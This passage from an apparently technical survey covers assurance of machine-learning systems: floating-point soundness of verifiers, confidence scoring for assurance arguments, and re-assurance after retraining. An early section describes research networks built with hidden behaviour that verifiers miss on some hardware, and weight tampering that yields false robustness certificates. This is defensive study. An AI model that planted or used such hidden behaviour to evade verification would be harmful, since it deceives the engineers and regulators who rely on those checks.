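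These were borderline images, so 82 out of 320 isn't the failure rate to expect for ordinary ones. Jia and Rinard reject the idea of proving a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has shown that such a small margin is enough. One alternative they suggest is to restrict the network to coarse, regularly spaced numbers, so that rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the error completely.

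In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that verifiers can give correct bounds for the mathematical function and still miss outputs of the deployed network, because its results depend on the precision and order of its calculations. They built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only in some computing environments. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when it handled one at a time. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks.

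Nobody would train such a network by accident, so the result matters most to a company that buys or downloads a model, which someone else could have tampered with. It also shows why a test report should record the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together.

Szász and colleagues describe a case in which the problem becomes manageable, though they don't offer a verifier that solves it. If the deployed software always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier that follows that order with the same precision and rounding can give correct bounds. This amounts to having an SL3 description. The condition is realistic in aviation, where Gauffriau and colleagues already expect the sequence of operations to be fixed so that engineers can calculate the longest running time.

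#### A certificate that allows for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, provides a bound of the kind that the robustness argument needs. His certificate starts from the gap between the scores that the running model actually produced. It holds if

gap − L × r − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where L limits how fast the exact gap can change, r is the radius, E₁ is the largest possible rounding error in the gap at the image itself, and E₂ is the largest possible one anywhere within the radius. Rounding counts twice because the argument has to go from the running model to the exact function at the original image, and back again at the disturbed one. In the stop-sign example, with the 0.5 gap measured on the running model and an error of 0.02 in each score, both terms are 0.04 and the radius falls to about 0.30.

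Murray calculates the error terms layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most a certain factor and adds its own rounding error, which grows with the number of products the layer sums. For sums of 1,000 products, the worst-case relative factor for this rounding error is about 0.00006 in 32-bit arithmetic but 0.63 in FP16, so the bound quickly becomes useless in FP16. The bound on each sum holds for any order of addition, so it covers one of the ways processors differ.

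He also looked for false certificates on ordinary networks, using an earlier certifier that assumes exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, he found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He found none among the certified test images at the usual radii for those networks, which are between 0.14 and 0.3. Rounding therefore seems to be a small threat to Lipschitz certificates for an honestly trained 32-bit network.

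An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray did this to the same networks while reducing accuracy by less than two percentage points. The earlier certifier then issued false certificates at the usual radii for 24 images on one network, 204 on another and 370 on the third. The new certificate rejects every case that his search refuted. It lowers certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks he tested. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10, but using measurements from a 64-bit run recovers most of it.

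Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the certificates come from separate Python code that nobody has formally verified. The theory covers feed-forward networks whose activation functions a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It excludes the sigmoid and tanh functions used in a standard LSTM, so it does not cover the helicopter weight estimator. The evidence that the estimator's embedded code follows the trained model still comes from 4,288 samples.

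## Whether confidence in a claim can be given a number

Even 4,288 samples leave some doubt about the helicopter weight estimator's embedded code. If engineers could quantify that doubt, a reviewer could compare it with a threshold to decide whether implementation may start. Quantifying doubt would also help much earlier, when a team must choose between the branches of an argument template before it has evidence for any of them.

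A number for confidence in a claim describes how much reason someone has to believe the claim. It is different from a failure rate, which is a property of the model, even when the claim is about a failure rate.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Idmessaoud and colleagues designed their scores for the early choice between branches and planned to add them to Capella. They use Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of weighing evidence that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Each claim gets three numbers:

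belief + disbelief + uncertainty = 1

A single probability of 0.5 could mean that the evidence is evenly divided or that there is no evidence. If confidence is instead written as (belief, disbelief, uncertainty), evenly divided evidence is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and no evidence is (0, 0, 1).

Experts score the evidence and, separately, the inference from the evidence to the claim. Suppose the claim is that the road-sign model is robust, and the evidence is a report of certified radii. An expert gives the report a belief of 0.9 and a disbelief of 0.05. The expert also has a belief of 0.95 that the model is robust if the report is right, and of 0.2 that it isn't robust if the report is wrong. If these judgements are independent, they combine by multiplication:

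belief in the claim = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

disbelief in the claim = 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

uncertainty = 1 − 0.855 − 0.01 = 0.135

Disbelief falls almost to zero because a wrong report mostly leaves the reader uncertain whether the model is robust. The three results become inputs for the claim one level up, and this repeats up to the top claim. When a claim requires several sub-claims to all be true, their belief values are also multiplied, so three independent sub-claims at 0.855 support a belief of at most 0.63.

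Few people think in these triples, so each expert instead gives a decision, meaning how acceptable the claim is, and a confidence in that decision. The formulas are

decision = (1 + belief − disbelief) / 2

confidence = belief + disbelief

The decision is the same as belief plus half the uncertainty. To recover the triple from an expert's answers, the formulas become

belief = (confidence + 2 × decision − 1) / 2

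disbelief = (confidence − 2 × decision + 1) / 2

Some experts' answers convert to impossible values. If an expert accepts a claim completely (decision 1) with a confidence of only 0.3, the resulting disbelief is −0.35, but disbelief can't be negative. Yet this seems a natural answer about a method that looks right but that hardly anyone has tried. The design of the questionnaire therefore matters a lot, and Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2023), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, worked on improving the conversion from experts' answers to numbers.

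### Three ways to make a model robust

Idmessaoud and colleagues applied the method to robustness, comparing three techniques. Two of them, Lipschitz training and randomized smoothing, appeared in the discussion of certificates. The third, certified robust training, trains a network so that a verifier can prove its radii more easily. The table gives their belief and disbelief scores, and the other columns are calculated from these scores.

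| Technique | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Decision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz training | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.955 | 0.93 |
| Certified robust training | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Because the inputs were expert judgements, the ranking shows which technique the experts trusted most, not which one produces the most robust model. The ranking can still help a team with no experience of its own. The scores also suggest that the experts had little against randomized smoothing, which ranks lower mainly because they were less sure about it.

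The gap between the top two scores is too small to rely on. If the 0.92 is the product of 0.96 for the evidence and 0.96 for the inference, lowering either to 0.93 would reduce the result to 0.89. The scores also measure only robustness, so they leave out any loss of accuracy from Lipschitz training.

*A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* concedes that numbers for confidence are often a naive encoding of answers that experts gave in words, and outlines a method without them. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet also offer a qualitative alternative. Such a calculation can take the weaker of two grades where the numerical one multiplies, so "high" evidence and a "medium" inference give a "medium" claim. This loses the difference between 0.92 and 0.89, which matters little if the experts never intended that precision. But a chain of ten "medium"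 steps is still graded "medium", although ten doubtful steps in a row should give less confidence than one.

### Where the doubt comes from

A team can't tell from an uncertainty of 0.07 what to do about it. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) look for the sources of doubt instead of a total. They find uncertainty in the environment, which is too varied to describe completely; in the sensors and datasets, which capture only part of it; and in the model, whose response to new inputs is hard to predict. These lead to what they call assurance uncertainty, or doubt about whether the assurance argument is complete and valid.

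They grade uncertainty on four levels, which they take from earlier work by Dow:

- Level 1 is variation in the world itself, such as sensor noise, which engineers can describe with a variance.
- Level 2 is doubt about a measured result, which they can describe with a confidence interval.
- Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and relevant. Subjective probabilities or evidence theory, the family that includes Dempster-Shafer, may be useful here.
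- Level 4 is doubt about whether anyone understands the structure of the problem. Reliable numbers are no longer possible, and people have to rely on qualitative judgement.

A team could measure robustness with a narrow confidence interval and still face severe uncertainty at levels 3 and 4, because nobody has shown that the test images resemble what the car will encounter.

Burton and Herd apply this to a model that recognizes pedestrians. One doubt, at level 4, is that the developers do not fully understand what counts as a pedestrian. The suggested remedies include requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, and restricting the environment in which it drives. A confidence score would not have led a team to those remedies, since the same 0.07 could equally mean that the model needs more test images. Burton and Herd attach each doubt to a context, a piece of evidence or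 an inference, using claim points like those in AMLAS. They also point out that quantitative methods need reliable input values, so the scores are uncertain and subjective too.

### Good scores that hide a bad one

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA report, 2016; journal version, 2017), Graydon and Holloway tested twelve techniques. Six use Dempster-Shafer theory or something close to it, five use Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from stated dependencies, and one uses weighted averages. Where they could, Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' own examples, then tried extreme inputs with the same rules and weights. They found implausible results for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and one had an example that didn't lend itself to variations.

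One technique uses Dempster-Shafer theory to calculate belief in the claim that engineers have dealt with all identified hazards. Under this technique, an argument is acceptable if belief is well above uncertainty.

| Argument | Belief | Uncertainty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, with favourable evidence for all | 0.801 | 0.099 | acceptable |
| The same, but the evidence for one hazard is strongly unfavourable | 0.765 | 0.096 | acceptable |
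| As in the row above, with 19 of the other hazards merged into one | 0.079 | 0.868 | not acceptable |

In the middle row, favourable evidence about twenty hazards hides the failure to deal with the remaining one. A team could use that score as an excuse not to investigate. In the last row, someone has counted the hazards differently, but the system and the evidence haven't changed.

Multiplying beliefs would expose the bad hazard, because a single 0.05 makes the product at most 0.05. But the product also depends on how engineers divide the claims. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident that a road-sign dataset has correct labels. If the team instead makes a separate claim for each of 43 kinds of sign, and the reviewer is 99% confident in each, the product is about 65%.

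One Bayesian-network technique barely responded to an important input. Its example gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe, assuming 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.4%. Another technique scores a hazard log by asking, among other things, whether someone other than its author verified it and whether there is information about the staff's competence. A log could therefore score very high even if that information showed that both its author and its verifier were incompetent.

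Graydon and Holloway found that three techniques rate evidence without considering the claim it supports. The method that Idmessaoud and colleagues use, which is newer than the review, avoids this particular fault because experts score the inference separately. A test report from sunny roads can be strong evidence about a model's performance in sunshine but weak evidence about its performance in fog, and experts can record that difference in the inference score.

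Graydon and Holloway also looked for favourable evidence. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated argument steps on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same step twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the kind of step. The technique's results differed from the students' ratings by about as much, 0.66 to 1.10 points. However, the experimenters had used the same ratings to set the technique's parameters, and the students may have been wrong.

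Surveys are weaker evidence. In one survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that another technique would make assessments more accurate, but nobody had measured whether it did. *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* also converts experts' decisions and confidence into Dempster-Shafer values, and its preliminary validation relies on a survey of safety experts.

### Checking the logic before calculating

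Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give the most detailed reply in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. In Assurance 2.0, their method for building and reviewing assurance cases, reviewers look for anything that might defeat the argument, resolve it, and check that each claim follows from the claims below it. Only then do they calculate confidence. The review would stop at the hazard with unfavourable evidence, or at a 0.1% confidence in the hazard list, before anyone produced a number. Bloomfield and Rushby consider Dempster-Shafer techniques unsuitable for the reasoning inside an argument because they assess its logic, the objections to it and its strength all at once.

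This answers the counterexamples, but it means that the number no longer determines the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that, and want to use confidence scores to compare arguments, find weak claims, and decide how much effort to put into a less critical system. They also argue that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, for example, people understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure.

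They have also changed their own calculation. They used to multiply confidence values or add up doubts, but this always gave very low confidence in the top claim, almost regardless of the argument's structure. They no longer recommend either calculation for general use. In the new method, the formula depends on the purpose of the sub-claims. If each sub-claim covers a different part of the parent claim, confidence in the parent is a weighted average of confidence in the sub-claims. If the sub-claims support the parent in different ways, as testing and static analysis might, confidence in the parent can be higher than in any single sub-claim.

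Averages still depend on how engineers divide the claims. Two equally weighted sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the first is replaced by ten sub-claims at 95% each, and all eleven are weighted equally, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because assessors would have less confidence in each small part than in the whole. That may be true, but somebody needs to check whether real assessors lower their scores by the right amount. Giving the ten parts half the total weight would keep the average at 72.5%, but this fix depends on assessors choosing the right weights.

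*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopted Assurance 2.0 partly because it answers Graydon and Holloway by calculating confidence only for sound arguments, and doing so conservatively. The claim that the calculation is conservative is weaker now that Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their older formulas for general use. The paper also describes interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, only one of whom spoke favourably of quantitative methods.

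### What threshold a precondition would need

Graydon and Holloway complain that few techniques come with a rule for turning a score into a decision. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that could supply one:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is the probability that the argument is right, R₁ is the risk if it is right, R₂ is the risk if it is wrong, and R is the overall risk.

Suppose a road-sign model misreads one sign in 100,000 if the argument for it is right, and one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. If the probability P that the argument is right is 0.95, the overall rate is about 6 in 100,000, and most of that comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. For the rate to fall to 2 in 100,000, P would have to be about 0.99.

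A Dempster-Shafer score gives several values that could be used as P. If the argument for this model had the same scores as Lipschitz training, its belief of 0.92 and decision of 0.955 would both fall below the threshold, while its plausibility (1 − disbelief) of 0.99 would just pass. Belief is the only safe choice for a precondition, because the other two count ignorance as support for the model. Even with belief, the threshold requires experts to distinguish 98% from 99% confidence, and students who rated the same step twice often differed by most of a point on a five-point scale.

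### How to test a confidence score

Much recent work aims to make the scores easier to use and understand. In *Certus* (2025), Diemert and Weber list problems that have limited the adoption of quantitative methods, including subjectivity and doubts about whether the results can be trusted. Their language, also called Certus, lets people express confidence in words that stand for fuzzy sets, which are categories with gradual edges, so confidence in a claim can be partly "high" and partly "very high". In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026), they estimate that Certus takes less effort on average than Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory, although its worst case is more complex. Less effort doesn't make a score more accurate, and an independent comparison would be welcome because Diemert and Weber invented Certus.

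*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) tests sensitivity by changing the belief in one assumption and recalculating confidence in the top claim. Lower confidence in the assumption reduces confidence in the claim, as it should. This check is useful, and the Bayesian network whose output barely changed when the hazard list was incomplete would have done badly on it. However, one input is labelled "Full Uncertainty" although its values are belief 0, disbelief 1 and uncertainty 0, which means total disbelief. A busy reviewer could also confuse the two.

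Graydon and Holloway propose three stronger tests. Different people who apply a technique to the same argument should get similar scores, different but acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar scores, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. The last test is very hard to carry out because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

Claims about trained models are easier to test because many can turn out true or false within one project. Before training, experts could score the claim that a model will reach 80% certified robust accuracy at a given radius, and the team could check the result afterwards. Over many such claims, about nine in ten with a decision score of 0.9 should turn out true. Distinguishing 0.955 from 0.94, the scores of the two leading robustness techniques, would take about 1,700 claims at each value, but a few dozen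 should be enough to find out whether claims scored 0.9 hold more often than claims scored 0.6.

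## Whether the links hold after the data or the model changes

Correcting 300 labels in a training dataset of 50,000 images changes only 0.6% of the data, but retraining the road-sign model will change nearly every weight. The test reports and certified radii for the old model then describe a model the car will no longer run. Repeating all the work would be safe but slow, and a team may put off corrections to avoid the delay. To repeat less, the team has to know which evidence depends on the items that changed.

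### What the team has to record

Engineers identify an exact version of a file by its fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code, which changes completely if a single pixel of an image changes. For a dataset, the team can list the fingerprint and label of every image and calculate a fingerprint of the list. If two datasets have different fingerprints, comparing their lists shows which images or labels differ.

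The road-sign model needs at least these records:

| Record | What it contains | Claim it helps to support |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version | Fingerprint, label and source of each image | The data cover the ODD and the labels are correct |
| Training run | Dataset version, code, software libraries, configuration and random seed | The training process was appropriate |
| Trained model | Fingerprint of the weights and a link to the training run | The model is accurate and robust |
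| Exported model | Fingerprint of the file, format and operator version | The model description is unambiguous |
| Implemented model | Code generator, compiler, their settings and the processor | The implementation still meets the requirements |
| Test report | Fingerprints of the model and dataset, version of the test code, and the result | Whichever claim cites the report |

A random seed is the number from which a computer generates the "random" starting weights and the order of the training images. It helps others repeat a training run, but rounding differences can still change the result slightly. The team therefore has to keep the trained weights as well as the instructions for producing them.

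With these records, a reviewer can start from the claim that "the model reads at least 97% of signs correctly" and find the test report, the model, the training run and the images. When someone discovers a wrong label, they can follow the same links from the image to every model trained on it and every car running one of those models.

Many machine-learning teams already keep much of this information through MLOps, a set of practices for automating the deployment and maintenance of models. Dataset versioning keeps each version of the data, experiment tracking records the training runs, and a model registry catalogues the trained models. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) consider these capabilities crucial for consistency and traceability in aircraft certification.

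However, these tools don't usually record the reasons. A registry may show that version 12 scored 97.2% and that somebody approved it, but not why 97% is enough or why the team believes the test images resemble British roads. DNV's *AssuranceOps* lists similar omissions, including which claim each piece of evidence supports and whether the evidence is still valid after an update. DNV sells assurance services, so it has an interest in making this criticism, but it seems right. A team can partly fix the problem by putting in each test report the identifier of the claim it supports, but somebody still has to write the justification in the assurance case.

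### Correcting the labels and retraining the model

Suppose a labelling company marked 360 photographs of 40 mph signs, all taken at dusk, as 70 mph. Of these, 300 are in the training dataset and 60 are in the 10,000-image verification dataset. The trained model seemed to read 9,700 of the verification images correctly, which just met a requirement of 97%.

Correcting the verification labels changes this result before anyone retrains the model. The model had learned from the same mistake, so it read 45 of the 60 signs as 70 mph, and the test counted those answers as right. It read the other 15 as 40 mph, and the test counted those as wrong. With the correct labels, the number of right answers is

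9,700 − 45 + 15 = 9,670

The model's real score is therefore 96.7%, which means it never met its requirement. It also misreads 40 mph as 70 mph, a particularly dangerous error. The team has to withdraw the claim for cars already on the road without waiting for a better model, and it may also have to stop those cars from relying on the sign reader at dusk.

The team then corrects both datasets and trains again. This produces new versions of the datasets, the training log, the weights, the exported file, the car's program and the test reports. The photographs, requirements, ODD, training code and compiler stay the same.

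To find out what this does to the argument, engineers carry out a change-impact analysis, which follows the links from the changed items to the claims. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an earlier approach that marks each part of an assurance case as "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". For the corrected labels, the marks might be:

| Claim | Effect of the correction | Mark |
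|---|---|---|
| The labels are correct | The earlier check missed 360 errors | Revise: find a better check and justify it |
| The images cover the ODD | 360 images move from "70 mph at dusk" to "40 mph at dusk" | Recheck: count both groups again |
| The two datasets share no recording trip | The trip numbers are the same | Reuse, or repeat the automatic check |
| The model is accurate and robust | All the results describe the old weights | Recheck: repeat the tests and proofs |
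| The model description is unambiguous | Only the weights differ | Reuse, after comparing the exported files |
| The implementation preserves the requirements | The new model has different outputs and a different error budget | Recheck: calculate the budget and compare outputs again |
| The program runs fast enough | It performs the same operations on different numbers | Reuse, if running time doesn't depend on the weights |

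Part of the robustness evidence may also carry over. If a formula keeps every layer within its Lipschitz limit regardless of the training data, the proof for that formula still holds. The certified radii don't carry over, because they depend on the new model's scores.

The precondition for implementing this model was robust(M) and covers(D, O) and unambiguous(S). Before implementing the new version, the team has to show again that the model is robust and recount the images to support the coverage claim. It can reuse the argument that the description is unambiguous.

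*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives much the same rule for evaluating AI in general. After an update, any link whose object, conditions or assumptions have changed must be checked again. Scoring procedures can often stay the same, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence when the model changes materially.

Software that follows links tends to flag too much. For example, it would flag the claim about running time because the program has changed. An engineer has to decide whether the change matters. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* notes that one existing method relies on manual inspection to remove such false alarms.

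The verification dataset also loses some of its value each time the team uses it. Suppose a test passes an inadequate model 5% of the time. If the team tests ten inadequate models in turn, and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Tests on the same images aren't independent, so the real figure will differ. The developers also now know about the 60 signs at dusk, so the new model should be tested on dusk photographs they haven't seen. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* suggests rotating the held-out test data, which reduces the problem but requires collecting and labelling more images.

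### Picardi's proposal for reusing an assurance case

AMLAS, the York group's method, would by default require a team to go through all six stages again for a retrained model. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, want the effort to be proportionate to the change. They take the idea from transfer learning, in which engineers keep some layers of a trained network fixed ("frozen") and retrain the others. Their process has three stages:

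1. The team develops the model and its assurance case with AMLAS. It then looks through the case for conditions that would invalidate the argument if they changed, and builds monitors for them.
2. An alarm from a monitor, or a developer's wish to improve the model, starts a review. People judge how the change affects the safety case and record their reasoning in a change impact report. They may decide to restrict where the system operates instead of retraining the model.
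3. If they do retrain, they choose a method that limits how much of the assurance case they have to redo. They repeat the affected AMLAS activities and update the monitors.

Evidence about historic data or frozen layers can still apply after an update that leaves them unchanged. If a new kind of road sign appears, for example, the team has to justify how it collected and labelled the new images, but may not have to do so again for the old ones. Picardi and colleagues say only that new assurance work on the unchanged parts "may be unnecessary".

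A partly retrained network can be written as g(h(x)), where h is the frozen part and g is the retrained part. Evidence about h alone, such as its Lipschitz constant, still applies, so the team needs only a new constant for g to bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. But accuracy depends on both parts together, so the team has to measure it again even after retraining only the last layer.

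Freezing layers is also a poor way to correct labels. The frozen part h learned from the 300 wrong labels too, and may have learned to discard the faint differences between "40" and "70" at dusk. If it did, retraining g cannot recover them. Freezing seems better suited to adding a new kind of sign.

Picardi and colleagues say they don't yet have a strategy for assuring a partly retrained model. They also have no guidance on when to collect new data, relabel existing data or restrict the system's use. They report no trial of transfer assurance, which is a plausible outline but still lacks the rules a reviewer would need.

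*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives another condition for reuse. If an updated component keeps to its interface contract, the team may only need to reassess that component. For the road-sign model, the contract would have to include accuracy and robustness, because a model that guesses at random could still meet a contract that only required it to take an image and return the name of a sign. According to the same paper, researchers still need to develop principled rules for how evidence changes over time.

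### When operation shows that an assumption was false

A claim can lose its support although nobody has changed the model. In an example from Picardi and colleagues, an object classifier has an accuracy of 0.87, and the safety case assumes that the system meets the object once in ten hours. If each meeting gives one classification, the expected rate of misclassifications is

0.13 × 0.1 = 0.013 per hour, or one in 77 hours

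Suppose a monitor counts 18 such objects in 100 hours, when the team assumed there would be 10. If the assumption were right, a count of 18 or more would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. At the observed rate, the model would misclassify an object every 43 hours. If the safety argument allows only one error in 70 hours, the team has to withdraw the claim. The assumption that connected the accuracy report to safety was false, although the report itself is still correct.

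The monitor counts the model's own detections, so the model may also have started to report objects that aren't there. An independent source of information helps tell these cases apart. Picardi and colleagues suggest a moisture sensor to warn when fog is too thick for a model to read road signs. They also suggest checking signs against the car's position, because a 30 mph sign on a British motorway is probably a false detection. The sign might still be a real one on a road alongside, so an engineer should look at some of the images before concluding that the model is wrong.

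Finding unfamiliar objects in images is harder. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes PROWL, a tool that looks for objects outside a train's operational design domain (ODD). Keynote slides by Zeller (2025), *safe.trAIn*, show it detecting a shopping trolley and a signal box, neither of which was in the ODD used there. PROWL also flags familiar objects when it doesn't detect their important features, as can happen with a person in an unusual pose, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean the ODD is wrong.

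The absence of alarms is only weak evidence that the assumptions are true. For example, a monitor designed to detect fog won't detect bilingual signs. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* warns that monitoring can't replace evidence gathered before deployment. This seems especially important for rare and serious failures, because the first sign of a problem could be an accident.

### Continuous assurance for trains

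Rail companies usually update safety-critical software only every few months or years, because reassessing it takes a long time. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, expect a model that detects obstacles on the track to need updates more often. An update may be needed because engineers find faults during operation, the surroundings change, or a new law requires extra tests.

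The process comes from safe.trAIn, a German research project on a regional train with no driver or other staff on board. It is meant to produce evidence for a GSN safety case at every stage of development. After tests on a computer and on the train's hardware, the model runs in "shadow mode", in which the team collects data but the model has no control over the train. The model may control the train in field tests only after this stage. An independent assessor examines the safety case before the train enters service, and monitoring then supplies data for the next version.

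Zeller's slides show the software pipeline the project built. It checks for changes, fetches the datasets, trains and verifies the model, then publishes it with a record of the run. It also stores images on which the model did badly and can reload them. Reusing these images is a sensible way to improve the model, but if any come from the verification dataset, the next test will no longer be independent.

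Engel and Ortmeier (2025), in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)*, describe SafAIre, the project's platform for evaluating models. They tested it with real datasets and models such as YOLO v7, a widely used object detector. The platform produces reproducible, digitally signed reports, so a reviewer can tell whether anyone has altered a result. The signature does not show whether the test was well designed.

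To structure the safety argument, the project used a list of 22 problems that can make AI unsafe, such as wrong labels and lack of robustness. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes the method, which aims to show systematically that each problem is absent. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that the pipeline can generate much of the evidence automatically, but that people have to carry out reviews and interpret some of the measurements. The project could not show that it had dealt with four of the problems:

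- differences between synthetic and real data;
- unreliable behaviour in rare cases;
- uncertainty in the model;
- gradual changes in the data during operation, known as data drift.

Data drift matters most for continuous assurance. Methods for detecting it exist, but the project hadn't applied them to the train. In 2023, Zeller and colleagues also listed two open problems: how to adapt the safety case automatically when the ODD or data changes, and how to reuse earlier results when assessing a changed system. The later summary by Zeller and Schnitzer describes automatic evidence but no automatic way to revise the argument.

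The project did not try the complete process on a train in service. According to DIN's *safe train*, the project developed the driverless system conceptually and validated it in a virtual test field. Zeller and Schnitzer say that the example safety case covered only certain functions and AI-specific aspects. Fraunhofer IKS calls the assessment by the project's inspection companies "conceptual".

A separate German project, AutomatedTrain, has gone further with hardware. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents* reports that engineers had completed laboratory tests and were fitting the system to two prototype trains to demonstrate driverless shunting and parking. The demonstration will show whether the technology works on real trains, but it won't test how to update a safety case after retraining.

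### Proposals for aviation and software patches

*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) adds a phase of operation and feedback to EASA's W-shaped life cycle. Data from flights can lead engineers to reconsider the model or its requirements and start another round of development. The framework also has to account for aircraft hardware, which an airline can't replace as often as software, so a retrained model may have to fit the processor already in the aircraft. Two earlier reports by EASA and the company Daedalean had left changes after certification for later study.

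*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) also finds that existing frameworks typically end at deployment, without a structured procedure for monitoring, retraining and recertifying a model. It proposes monitoring at three levels: the model's performance and data, the system and the people who supervise it, and trends across the fleet. Monitoring results could lead to retraining, a design change or a report to the regulator. The work drew on six expert interviews, whose participants agreed that continuous monitoring was necessary. The framework is still conceptual, and the paper leaves pilot projects to future research.

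Tools for ordinary software are somewhat more mature. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes the Evidential Tool Bus, which produces a dated assurance record after each software patch so an authority can see what changed and why. The paper rates it at technology readiness level 5 to 6, roughly meaning it has been tested in a relevant environment but not proven in routine service. A patch usually changes a few identifiable lines, so engineers can often trace its effects more precisely than the effects of retraining.

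### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices agree on some changes before making them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends that the plan contain:

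- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The guidance consists of recommendations and covers the three main routes to market, including the one for the highest-risk devices. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, the first final version replaced a draft from April 2023. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

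For a model that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it with images from new scanners. The plan could specify who labels the images, which unseen scans the manufacturer uses for testing, and what share of strokes the model must still find, such as at least 95%. If the new model finds only 94%, the old one stays in use. Changing the model to look for tumours would fall outside this plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission.

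This arrangement lets the regulator examine the reasoning before the evidence exists, so the manufacturer can't choose a convenient test after seeing the results. It works less well for unexpected changes. For example, a plan could cover retraining with corrected labels, but if the labelling method itself turns out to be unreliable, the plan may depend on that same method.

The limit in such a plan should stay the same across versions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes arguments that compare the safety of each version with the one before it. If each update may reduce accuracy by up to 0.2 percentage points, ten updates can reduce it by 2 points while passing every comparison. Also comparing each version with a fixed requirement prevents this.

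European railways have general rules for change but no comparable plan specifically for retrained models. FP3-IAM4Rail's *Whitepaper SafeAI IAM4Rail* (2025) identifies Implementing Regulation 402/2013 as the basis for assuring safety-relevant changes. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) explains the three ways to judge whether a risk is acceptable under this regulation: following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly.

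No generally accepted code exists for safety-critical machine learning, and driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run on protected tracks. That mostly leaves explicit risk estimation. A company might want to use its previous model as the similar system, but doing so repeatedly could allow the same gradual decline.

### Whether automatic re-checking is enough

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a broader pattern of "continuous recertification", in which safety arguments and evidence change along with the system. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes one way to do this. In the GSN diagram, engineers mark goals whose evidence is incomplete or needs monitoring. When the system changes, tools repeat the checks for simple goals, and people handle complex or high-impact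 ones.

A tool can test every version in the same way and replace the old report each time. When checks take less work, it is easier to correct a known fault quickly, and reviewers have more time for questions that need judgement.

But repeating a check doesn't show that it was the right check. Suppose the original evidence for correct labels was a review of 100 images chosen at random. The 360 errors made up 0.6% of the 60,000 images in the two datasets, so the probability that the review found none of them was

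0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If the next delivery of images contains a similar share of errors, an automatic pipeline that repeats the same review will probably pass it too. The assurance case would then contain a new report with the correct fingerprints and a false claim about the labels. The team has to change the argument, for example by requiring a separate sample for each labelling company and each kind of lighting.

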